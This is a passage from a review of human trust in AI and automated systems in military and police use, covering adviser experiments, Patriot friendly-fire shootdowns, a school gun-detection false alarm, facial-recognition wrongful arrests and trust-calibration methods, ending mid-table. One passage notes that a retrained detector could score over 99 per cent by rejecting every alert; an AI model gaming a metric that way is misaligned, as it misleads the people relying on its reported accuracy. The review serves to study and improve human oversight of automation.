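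After adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while this made little difference to the matched members of the public. This is probably the study's best sign of good calibration, because the cadets were responding to evidence about *r*.

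The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to expect benefits from it. But on balance they rejected the statement that AI is more accurate than people, which the public tended to accept.

Military training may explain the difference, but the comparison can't establish that. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered in 2025. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets also did much better during practice, getting 77 per cent correct against the public's 52 per cent. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores, but not for every other difference between the groups. Cadets are also students who have not yet had to make such decisions in combat.

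Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the trials they examined, and conclude that training reduces over-reliance but not aversion to algorithms. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the cadets' total was 516 trials, about as many as all their easy trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9 = 524). The count therefore seems to include trials in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. If so, the 45 per cent figure greatly exaggerates how often people rejected good advice and can't show whether cadets accepted it more often than the public did.

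Experienced professionals can also follow a wrong recommendation. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose an airport in several scenarios. In one, an AI recommendation and the company's preference both favoured Hanover, but the traffic there made it a poor choice. One of the eight pilots without AI support chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with six of the eight who received a recommendation. In two groups of eight with other forms of AI support, four and three pilots did so. Because the groups were so small, the increase in risk from the recommendation could be anything from nothing to nearly fortyfold.

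With a recommendation in front of them, most of the pilots never thought about the traffic, whereas people in the drone-strike task formed an opinion and then gave it up. The deferral formula treats *p* as fixed, but advice that comes early can lower *p* by narrowing what a person considers. A soldier who sees a box around a "gunman" before looking at the rest of the picture could make the same mistake as the pilots.

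### Advice on moral decisions

Some decisions have no agreed right answer, so a robot can influence people without being measurably wrong. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an adviser, either a humanoid robot or a person. The cadets then faced a dilemma that pitted soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. They made an initial judgement, received written advice from their adviser to choose the utilitarian option, meaning the one with the best overall outcome, and judged again. They then received the opposite advice, to protect the civilians, and judged a third time.

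About half the cadets moved towards the utilitarian option after the first piece of advice, whether it came from the robot or the person. Most of them moved again after the opposite advice, often back to where they had started. The cadets apparently gave the robot no special authority. The experiment lasted three months, far longer than most of its kind. But people may also change an answer because somebody asks them again, and since every cadet received advice, the experiment can't show how many would have shifted without it.

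Whether an AI's advice is aggressive or cautious also affects decisions to attack. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, listed by Belgium's Royal Military Academy, participants made simulated decisions with no AI, an aggressive AI or a cautious one. The AI's advice influenced their choices in morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when either AI was involved. That is worrying if the human decision to fire is meant to be the safeguard, as it was in DARPA's test at Fort Knox. People who feel less responsible may also check the advice less, though the experiment did not establish this.

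### Police officers and advice that confirms their view

Police officers tended to trust algorithmic advice when it matched what they already thought. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch officers short scenarios about suspects fleeing a robbery, a burglary or a stabbing. The officers had to choose between two places to go, and an AI recommended either the one that police experience favours or the other. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to escape by fast car, so most would go to the place near the motorway.

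The officers' trust in recommendations without explanations averaged 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the recommendations matched their professional judgement, and 4.7 when they didn't. Explanations made no significant difference. Officers were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are more prone to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits one's beliefs, than to following machines blindly.

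Some of this preference is justified. If an officer and an AI are each right 72 per cent of the time and make independent errors, they are right in 87 per cent of the cases where they agree. When they disagree, the AI has only a 50 per cent chance of being right. A well-calibrated person would therefore trust it more when it agrees. The difference in trust was modest, and even recommendations that went against professional judgement scored above the middle of the scale.

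If officers act only on advice they agree with, they make the same decisions they would have made alone, and the AI only makes them more confident. Selten and colleagues point out that officers also won't correct an AI that shares their errors. This is a particular danger with a robot that learns from its operator. The more it copies the operator's choices, the more of the operator's errors it shares, so it agrees more often and its agreement is less informative.

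Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, found a similar pattern among 12 retired Dutch officers. Over eight rounds, the officers chose where to send patrols, using notes from traditional police work and an AI's advice. Half wrote that they reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's choice. Several appreciated its advice when it matched their own view. One rejected the whole idea because "you cannot train a system to do policing".

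On average, the officers chose correctly in four of the eight rounds, and the 180 members of the public in three. The police notes pointed to the right place in five rounds and the AI in four, so following the notes every time would have scored higher than either group's average. These scores should not be taken as a measure of police skill, because the researchers decided in advance which place counted as correct, and real patrols have no predetermined answer. Twelve members of the public said they went with the AI when an explanation was too hard to follow. People can therefore over-trust an AI without believing that it is better, and a rating of its ability would not detect this.

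Evidence on serving officers is still limited. In Selten and colleagues' experiment, Dutch police officers answered a questionnaire in 2021 without time pressure. Mehrotra and colleagues recruited retired officers because serving ones were hesitant to take part. A British study of law-enforcement professionals, listed in the College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, was still recruiting in July 2026.

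### Good advice that people ignore

Some people give a machine's information no weight at all. The Australian Army Research Centre put participants through simulated battlefield scenes in which they had to decide whether to shoot, with or without an AI that analysed what they could see. The centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* says that most work in this field assumes people will at least consider such information, but that its own findings suggest they may not. The study has the advantage of recording what people did in the simulation instead of asking them in a survey. But ignoring an AI is a mistake only if its information was worth using, and a person who has to decide quickly may not have time to look at it.

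Research on courts gives a clearer example of under-reliance because researchers can compare people's predictions with the algorithm's. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's own. In another experiment in the review, people changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7 per cent of cases.

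The 7 per cent is far below the rates at which people gave way to the robot in Holbrook and colleagues' drone-strike task, but it includes cases where the algorithm agreed with the person, while the drone-strike rates cover only disagreements. People in the drone-strike task were also unsure of a memory a few seconds old, whereas someone judging a defendant may have firm opinions and plenty of time. To tell whether police officers or soldiers rely too much or too little on a robot, researchers would have to record each disagreement and who turned out to be right. Neither Dutch police experiment could do this, because the suspect was fictional and there was no correct answer about which way the suspect had fled.

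## Field accidents and police errors linked to over-trust

After an accident, investigators can usually find out whether the machine was right, which was not possible in either Dutch police experiment. They can often also reconstruct what the operators saw and how long they had to decide. But they only examine cases that went wrong, so accidents show how over-trust can cause harm but not how often it does.

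### How over-trust leads to harm

Over-trust does no harm by itself. An operator has to trust a machine more than it deserves and therefore check it less. The machine then has to make an error that gets past the operator, and nobody further along must catch it. A rough formula for the result is

harmful errors = *N* × *e* × *m* × *b*

*N* is the number of decisions and *e* is the machine's error rate. The operator misses a share *m* of the errors, and later barriers, such as a requirement that headquarters approve a shot, fail to stop a share *b* of the errors the operator missed.

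Suppose a detector makes 10,000 identifications and gets 100 of them (1 per cent) wrong. If the operator and the headquarters each miss a tenth of the errors that reach them, one error does harm. If the operator becomes less careful and misses half, five do. If the headquarters also misses half, because it assumes that the operator has checked, 25 do, even though the detector's error rate has not changed.

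Time pressure raises *m* and rules out waiting to see whether the situation becomes clearer. Lost communications can remove the later barriers altogether, because headquarters can't veto a shot it doesn't know about.

Supervising many machines has a similar effect. If each drone sends an alert every two minutes and each alert takes 25 seconds to check, an operator with one drone spends about a fifth of the time checking. With six drones, the same operator has time to check only four alerts in five. An unchecked alert therefore doesn't prove over-trust, because the operator might trust the drones exactly as much as they deserve.

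The formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently. If a single fault can cause several of them to fail, a system with three barriers may be little safer than a system with one.

### A British jet that looked like a missile

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for over 35 years, writes that the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 led the Army to trust the automatic mode more than it deserved.

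Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The Tornado was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun descending towards its base. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

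The system queried the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" equipment (IFF), which should reply automatically to a coded signal, but received no reply. The Patriot crew then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

The missing IFF reply added little evidence that the target was hostile, although it looked like confirmation, because Patriot's software had already counted it as one sign of a hostile missile. The broken equipment therefore helped cause the false classification and also removed the best means of correcting it.

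The crew had few other ways to check whether an aircraft was friendly. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. They had also not received the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

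Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software was likely to reclassify it when its flight path changed. But the crew deciding whether to fire couldn't know that, and waiting could have killed them if the aircraft had really been a missile.

The Ministry of Defence summary reports that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training focused more on generic threats than on false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

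### Two accounts of how an F/A-18 was lost

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 near Karbala, Iraq. Investigators and Hawley give different accounts of how it happened.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

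In Hawley's 2017 account, the false missile track came from electromagnetic interference, not from the radar mistaking the jet for a missile. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had told units to keep Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before anything fired. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, which has its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

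The accounts describe different errors. In Central Command's account, people believed and acted on a false identification. They also gave too much weight to agreement between two batteries. As with an officer and an AI that share errors, such agreement means little if both batteries tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they run the same software.

In Hawley's account, the officer had a faulty mental model of the system. He either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He could have doubted the track and still given the same order. The standby rule was meant as an extra barrier, but it gave an order to prepare the same effect as an order to fire.

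The matter can't be settled from the published versions. Hawley himself had described the jet as misclassified in an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). A journalist's recollection, in a report collected by the AI Incident Database, supports the idea that Patriot sometimes produced tracks of things that weren't there. He remembers operators in a command post staring at their screens when a technician from the manufacturer burst in, shouting, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!"

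### What the investigators blamed

| Investigation | What it blamed or found |
| --- | --- |
| British board (Tornado) | Overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, an isolated battery, missing IFF codes, the Tornado's faulty IFF, poor routing, misleading instructions to aircrew |
| US Central Command (Tornado) | IFF failure; the crew fired in "perceived self-defense"; no negligence |
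| US Central Command (F/A-18) | Mistakes by two batteries and a command centre that reinforced one another; no disciplinary action |
| US Army board (both) | Rote training and too little expertise; Hawley says it recommended a reprimand for the officer who directed the F/A-18 engagement |
| Defense Science Board (both) | Poor IFF, poor sharing of information, and a way of operating that was too automatic for the conditions |
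| Hawley (both) | Unwarranted trust, which grew out of design, training, staffing and the Army's culture |

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's findings on the Tornado, which are much narrower than the British board's. The two sets of findings don't contradict each other, because a crew can follow bad rules without being negligent.

Patriot crews had learned to trust the system as if they faced the heavy missile attack it was built for. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, explains why so much trust was a poor fit for this war. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so only 69 per cent of its alarms would be correct.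 With 900 missiles instead of nine, more than 99 per cent of the same software's alarms would have been correct.

The record against ballistic missiles was also poor evidence about other kinds of target. In his 2007 report, Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriots in the war, of which nine hit ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. The Tornado was the only one of the 11 targets that Patriot had labelled an anti-radiation missile. A crew could have had good reason to trust the system's ballistic missile warnings but no combat evidence about its anti-radiation missile warnings.

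According to Hawley, a series of tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but the Army did not fully correct this in software updates or cover it in operators' training. Units also routinely gave key posts to inexperienced people, and he describes their culture as one of "trusting the system without question". The Army's own board considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

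In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army against relying on the automatic mode, so he had reason to see the shootings as proof that he was right. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the largely automatic way of operating and the training that taught crews to trust the software, and it finished its work in June 2004, before Hawley's team gave its first briefing that October. The two groups appear to have reached these views separately, which makes their agreement more convincing.

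Over-trust doesn't fully explain these accidents. If the Tornado's IFF had worked, the aircraft would have survived even if the Patriot crew had trusted the system completely. Telling friend from enemy was also difficult without Patriot's automation. The Defense Science Board describes a third incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The U.S. Army identifies the aircraft as an F-16 and says nobody was hurt.

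The crews also had less freedom to distrust the machine than the term "over-trust" implies. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, with no IFF response from the aircraft and a symbol on their display moving towards them. People in the Army's training, development and command organisations had years to compare Patriot's reputation with its test results, and there is a stronger case that they over-trusted it.

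### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In one police case, people correctly rejected a computer-generated gun alert, but armed officers came anyway. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was outside with friends after football practice. Omnilert, a program that searches school camera images for guns, flagged a bag of Doritos in his hand.

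Omnilert's staff first looked at the image, then forwarded it because it closely resembled a gun, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* gives the times of the events that followed.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
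| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The school system's head of safety, a safety manager and a police official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | Kenwood's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. He and three friends allege in a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that police handcuffed all four. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports the complaint's claim that the three reviewers had recognised the object as a bag of crisps. No court has ruled on their claims.

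Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the cancellation had no effect, and the Baltimore Banner reports the main findings. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. Someone studying an image on a phone can miss a new text message, and the principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The lawsuit instead alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

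Under the school system's procedure, its safety staff decide whether to send police, and everyone else, including the principal, receives alerts only for information. But the alert showed the principal a picture of a possible gun, and the principal could still bypass the procedure with an ordinary telephone call. Investigators heard that principals had been trained in person, but the school system had no attendance records to prove it. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips* reports that this principal had received no training.

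It's doubtful that the principal over-trusted Omnilert. UA.News also reports that the principal's message to the school's officer said the object "might not" be a weapon. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance of a gun at a school might reasonably want a police officer to look. That person would be relying on the system without trusting it much, as when someone sends a robot to a bomb whether or not they think it is good at the job.

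The officers who arrived relied on a report from other people. Between the principal's message and the precinct's dispatch, the wording changed from "might not" to a suspicious person with a weapon, and the report lost both the software's uncertainty and the reviewers' conclusion. The lawsuit claims that the officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. If so, they missed the last chance to catch the error. The police department said its officers responded appropriately to the information they had.

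The system sent the original alert and its cancellation to the same ten people in the police department, but none of them stopped the response. Sending a warning to more people doesn't necessarily add safeguards, because each may assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

Omnilert's figures would also have made its alerts hard to judge. According to the complaint, this alert had a confidence rating of 90 per cent. The inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had needed a call to the police. The two figures measure different things, and alerts with high ratings may be right more often than the rest. But someone who read the rating as a 90 per cent chance of a gun would probably have trusted it far too much.

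Besides trust, other plausible causes are that the software was wrong, the notification system was badly designed, and staff didn't follow the procedure. Allen's grandfather believes that race also played a part, and asks whether the principal would have reported white students. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which analyzes objects and movement. That finding doesn't answer the grandfather's question, which is about how people responded to the alert.

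In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the school superintendent said that the program had done what it was supposed to do and that "humans have to verify" its alerts. People did verify this alert correctly, in about two minutes, but their verdict was not acted on.

The same product has also missed a real gun. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot another student dead and then killed himself. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, a lawsuit alleges that Omnilert failed to detect the gun. A school spokesman said the gunman wasn't close enough to a camera. There was no alert for an operator to over-trust, but the school district may have relied too heavily on the cameras, since the school had no traditional metal detectors. The lawsuit doesn't establish why the district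 chose cameras over metal detectors.

### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

Police have also arrested people whom facial-recognition software wrongly matched to a suspect. *Williams v. City of Detroit* concerns one of the first known arrests of this kind. In 2018, a thief took watches from a Detroit shop. Police ran a blurry still from the shop's security video through facial-recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams as a possible match. The report sent to the detective said the match was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest.

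The detective then showed a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the video. The contractor picked Williams. In January 2020, police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

The line-up had the same weakness as the Tornado's unanswered IFF query, although it looked like independent evidence. Software that searches millions of photographs for a face like the one in a video will often find someone who looks like the thief, whether or not he is the thief. A witness who compares the same video with a line-up will then tend to choose that person. Her choice confirms only the resemblance that the software had already found.

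Bad police work can explain much of this case without over-trust. Even a detective with little trust in the software should have asked where Williams was at the time of the theft. But a match gives an investigator a suspect and a reason to stop looking for others, just as the airport recommendation seems to have given pilots a reason to stop looking for alternatives.

Williams's case was one of several. The *Washington Post*'s *Arrested by AI* (2025) reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by facial recognition without independent evidence linking them to the crime, and it counted at least eight wrongful arrests. An error rate can't be calculated from these figures because many departments don't disclose how often they use the software. The cases do show that a warning printed on a match offers little protection if the next person in the process can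 ignore it.

### When people don't trust a system that works

Patriot also illustrates the opposite problem. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, no longer let the batteries fire on their own authority, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that the batteries needed specific permission for each shot, and that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly to get it. In his view, this took Patriot out of the fight.

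The restriction made flying near a Patriot battery safer, but it left the people the battery protected less safe because it covered every kind of target, including ballistic missiles. Patriot's main weakness was mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles, while defence against ballistic missiles was the function that had worked best. It had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

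This may or may not count as under-trust. Two of 11 engagements had hit friendly aircraft, nobody could yet be sure why, and Iraq was running out of missiles. An Air Force commander might have judged Patriot correctly and decided that its protection was no longer worth the risk. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody died as a result, but Hawley attributes this to luck.

A civilian accident shows more clearly how overriding a correct automated instruction can kill people. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, but they followed the controller and descended. The cargo plane's crew followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing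 all 71 people on board.

The Russian crew may not have distrusted the system so much as trusted the controller more. They had only seconds to work out that the system was right and the controller was wrong. Germany's accident investigators found that the rules on which instruction to obey were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller was working alone at two stations, and the main telephone lines were down for maintenance.

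### What carries over to robots that learn

None of the machines in these police and military cases is known to have learned from use in the field. Most well-documented accidents of this kind involve fixed software. Detailed inquiries into accidents with police drones or military ground robots are hard to find, and a news report of a crash can't establish over-trust unless it shows what the operator was relying on.

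Hawley describes how updates gradually changed Patriot, over about 25 years, from a system that people controlled to one that people supervised. Training, staffing and procedures did not keep up. A vehicle that retrains in a day could go through a similar change much faster, and its crew might still have habits that suited last month's version.

The problem of checks that share a fault also applies to adaptive robots. Two drones that learned from the same data may make the same mistake about the same person, and an operator who treats the second drone's result as confirmation would repeat the error that Central Command described. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, expects forces to be able to retrain swarms of small uncrewed systems with a few keystrokes. A new error would then spread as quickly as an improvement, and every robot would confirm it.

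Robots that learn separately can develop different faults. One drone may learn to mistake a garden tool for a rifle while another does not, and a warning about the first would then mislead the operator of the second.

Fixed software has an advantage after an accident because its faults don't change. Once investigators knew that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile, the Army could teach crews to expect that error. A list of an adaptive robot's known faults may be out of date after the next retraining. Investigators may not even be able to reproduce the error unless someone has saved the software version in use that day and the robot's sensor data.

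Learning could also have prevented some of these errors. A Patriot that learned from local flights might have recognised that a jet descending towards a friendly air base at that speed and height was probably returning to land. But an enemy who discovered this could send an aircraft along the same path.

Omnilert's thousands of false alerts would also be useful for training. But real guns at schools are so rare that the program could improve its score on past alerts by rejecting every one. Fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts needed the police, so a version that did this would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time but would never find a gun.

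## Correcting trust during a mission

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to question the symbol on their screen, and the screen gave them little reason to doubt it. Researchers have tried to correct operators' trust during a mission by having the robot explain its actions, show how certain it is, warn operators who rely on it too much, apologise after an error or hand over control.

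Most tests of these remedies measure whether trust went up. That doesn't show that trust became better calibrated, because a message that raises trust in a robot that performs poorly makes calibration worse. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that judging calibration requires independent evidence of how well the system performs.

### Explaining what the robot is doing

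The US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida used the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that accompanies an infantry squad, to study how robots can explain their behaviour. Their model had three levels of information: the robot's current actions and plans, the reasoning behind them, and the predicted outcomes. The early studies compared ways of displaying this information and led to a set of icons that a soldier could read at a glance.

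According to ScienceBlog, participants in the third and last study watched a simulated squad and its robot go through a training course, then rated the robot. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood events and did the wrong thing. It always gave all three levels of information. In some trials it also shared the logic behind its decisions, so the study compared a brief explanation with a fuller one.

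People who saw the robot make a mistake trusted it less and rated it as less reliable, even when they received the fuller explanation. Their ratings recovered only slowly, even if the robot made no more mistakes, and they remained less confident in those ratings until the end.

That isn't necessarily a failure of transparency, because a robot probably deserves less trust just after it has made a mistake. An explanation that kept trust high would have made people ignore good evidence. The extra information did raise trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information, but this is an improvement only if the robot was good at those tasks. Participants also only watched the robot and never had to decide whether to follow it, so the study can't show whether explanations change reliance.

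Plain facts about reliability may be more useful than an account of the robot's reasoning. In the experiment with four simulated drones that de Visser and colleagues reproduce, people who knew that one drone was faulty made more accurate judgements than people who didn't. When all four drones were perfect, people who knew this checked far fewer images. Knowing the drones' reliability therefore improved calibration, even though distrust spread from the faulty drone to the sound ones. But a screen can only display a drone's reliability if somebody knows it, which is difficult when the drone has recently retrained.

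### Showing uncertainty

A robot can also say how certain it is each time it gives advice. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested this with 64 civilians and 65 military personnel. Participants watched videos of two house searches, filmed from the searcher's point of view, in which a small drone flew ahead and reported on each floor. In one house the drone reported only that a floor was clear, while in the other it added a figure, such as "70% certainty". On the second floor of each house the drone was wrong, and the searcher came across a thief or a smoking bomb that didn't go off.

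Both groups had slightly more trust in the drone that gave percentages, by 0.26 points among civilians and 0.19 among military personnel on a six-point scale. Civilians also lost less trust in it after the error. The military group showed no clear difference in how much trust it lost.

A percentage is more useful than a bare all-clear, which helps justify the extra trust even though both drones made the same error. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a gunman, the careful soldier in the earlier model of the house search should send in the armoured robot, while the hurried one should go in without it. If the drone only reported "clear", both soldiers would go in without the robot.

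This works only if the percentages are accurate. For example, about 70 per cent of the floors that a drone reports as clear with 70 per cent certainty should be clear, and three reports per house are too few to check that. The drone in the videos also advised the searcher to move forward at 70 per cent certainty, which would be reckless in a house that might contain a bomb.

Operators also have to notice the figure and act on it. Kox and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which people who could see an automated car's uncertainty spent more time on other tasks but took over faster when necessary. A drone experiment had a less encouraging result.

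### Warning an operator who relies too much

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had people fly a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect the road or examine the picture themselves. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm reduced visibility and the drone's accuracy fell to 50 per cent. An indicator in the corner of the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

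People who had only this indicator inspected 15 per cent of checkpoints by hand in good weather and 22 per cent in the storm, a rise that could easily be due to chance. They could see that the drone had become unreliable, but mostly kept using it.

Other participants received warnings when they relied on the drone too much. The method behind the warnings uses three quantities:

- *P*auto, the chance that the drone gets a checkpoint right
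- *P*man, the chance that the person gets it right by hand
- *P*trust, the person's own estimate of *P*auto

A program can't observe *P*trust. But a person who hands a checkpoint to the drone presumably expects it to do better than they would. If the person is in fact better than the drone, the program counts the choice as over-trust:

over-trust = the person chooses the drone, although *P*man > *P*auto

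The program gives a warning when the current choice and at least one of the previous two meet this condition. Each group received a different warning: a red triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the text "This choice might not be a good idea."

| Warning | People | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
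| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Text | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |

All four groups with warnings did significantly more by hand in the storm, and the text warning worked best. The share of the text group that triggered a warning fell from 45 per cent at the tenth checkpoint to 7 per cent at the fifteenth, while the share of the cartoon group rose from 47 to 63 per cent.

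The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, but the figures are close to what one would expect. People who inspected by hand in the storm were right 86 per cent of the time. If *m* is the share of checkpoints that people inspect by hand, then

expected accuracy = 0.86*m* + 0.50(1 − *m*)

This gives 58 per cent without warnings and 73 per cent with the text. The text group was also significantly better at telling potholes from sound road. Doing everything by hand should have given about 86 per cent, so the best warning closed about half of the gap between having no warnings and working by hand.

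Whether the warnings corrected anyone's trust is less clear. Nobody asked the participants how much they trusted the drone, and the warnings' wording is close to an instruction, so people may have obeyed without changing their minds. The experiment also ended during the storm, so it did not show whether people would have gone back to the drone once better weather made it trustworthy again. The results exclude another 78 people who flew off course and ran out of time, so they describe the more capable pilots.

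People may also choose the drone for reasons other than trust, such as saving time. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds and a manual one 15. They suggest multiplying *P*man by a factor, *γ*, that is below 1 when someone has reason to avoid the manual task. With *γ* at 0.5, a manual accuracy of 0.86 would count as 0.43, below the drone's 0.50, and the program would not alert the person. Okamura and Yamada propose finding *γ* through experiments, but the right value for a soldier under fire could change within a minute.

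The method also fails if the robot gets worse and the program doesn't detect it. A weather sensor that can detect a storm can't detect decoys, so if an enemy uses them to fool the detector, the program will still put *P*auto at 0.90. An operator who becomes suspicious and starts checking by hand, with an accuracy of 0.86, would then meet the method's definition of under-trust. The program would prompt that operator to reconsider, even though they were right to doubt the drone. Retraining that makes a robot worse could have the same effect.

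*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a newer method, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator. It compares how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a cue, and uses the result to determine whether to show one. Selective methods like this are attractive partly because watching a constant display adds to an operator's workload.

### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

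Designers usually want to restore trust after a robot makes an error. Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, had 66 people, mostly students, walk back to base in a shooting game while a robot reported whether enemies were near. The robot missed an enemy, then admitted that its advice had been wrong. Depending on the group, it also apologised, explained that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, did both or did neither.

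Trust clearly recovered only in the group that heard both the robot's regret and its explanation. But this group had lost the most trust before the robot apologised, so it had the most to regain. It still ended with less trust than the group that heard only the admission. People were also less willing to follow the robot's advice after the error, and neither the regret nor the explanation measurably changed this.

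In the house-search videos, half the participants heard the drone blame a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection and apologise for putting them in danger. Civilians' trust then rose by 0.80 points, compared with 0.34 without the apology. The apology had no significant effect on the military group, some of whom said afterwards that people in the armed forces admit mistakes but don't usually say "I am sorry". That may explain the result, but Kox and colleagues analysed the two groups separately and did not show that the apology affected them differently.

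Worryingly, the civilians trusted the drone more when it reported that its own camera was at fault. Nobody had repaired the camera, so they had a reason to trust the drone less on the next floor.

A robot may also deliberately put someone in danger for the sake of the mission. In Kox, Hennekens and colleagues' *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), 44 students followed a virtual robot dog or human soldier through an area with hidden explosives. One exploded a few metres ahead. The guide then said either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had taken the quickest route because they were losing time. Each student heard one explanation on each of two missions, and rated the guide from 1 to 5.

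| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
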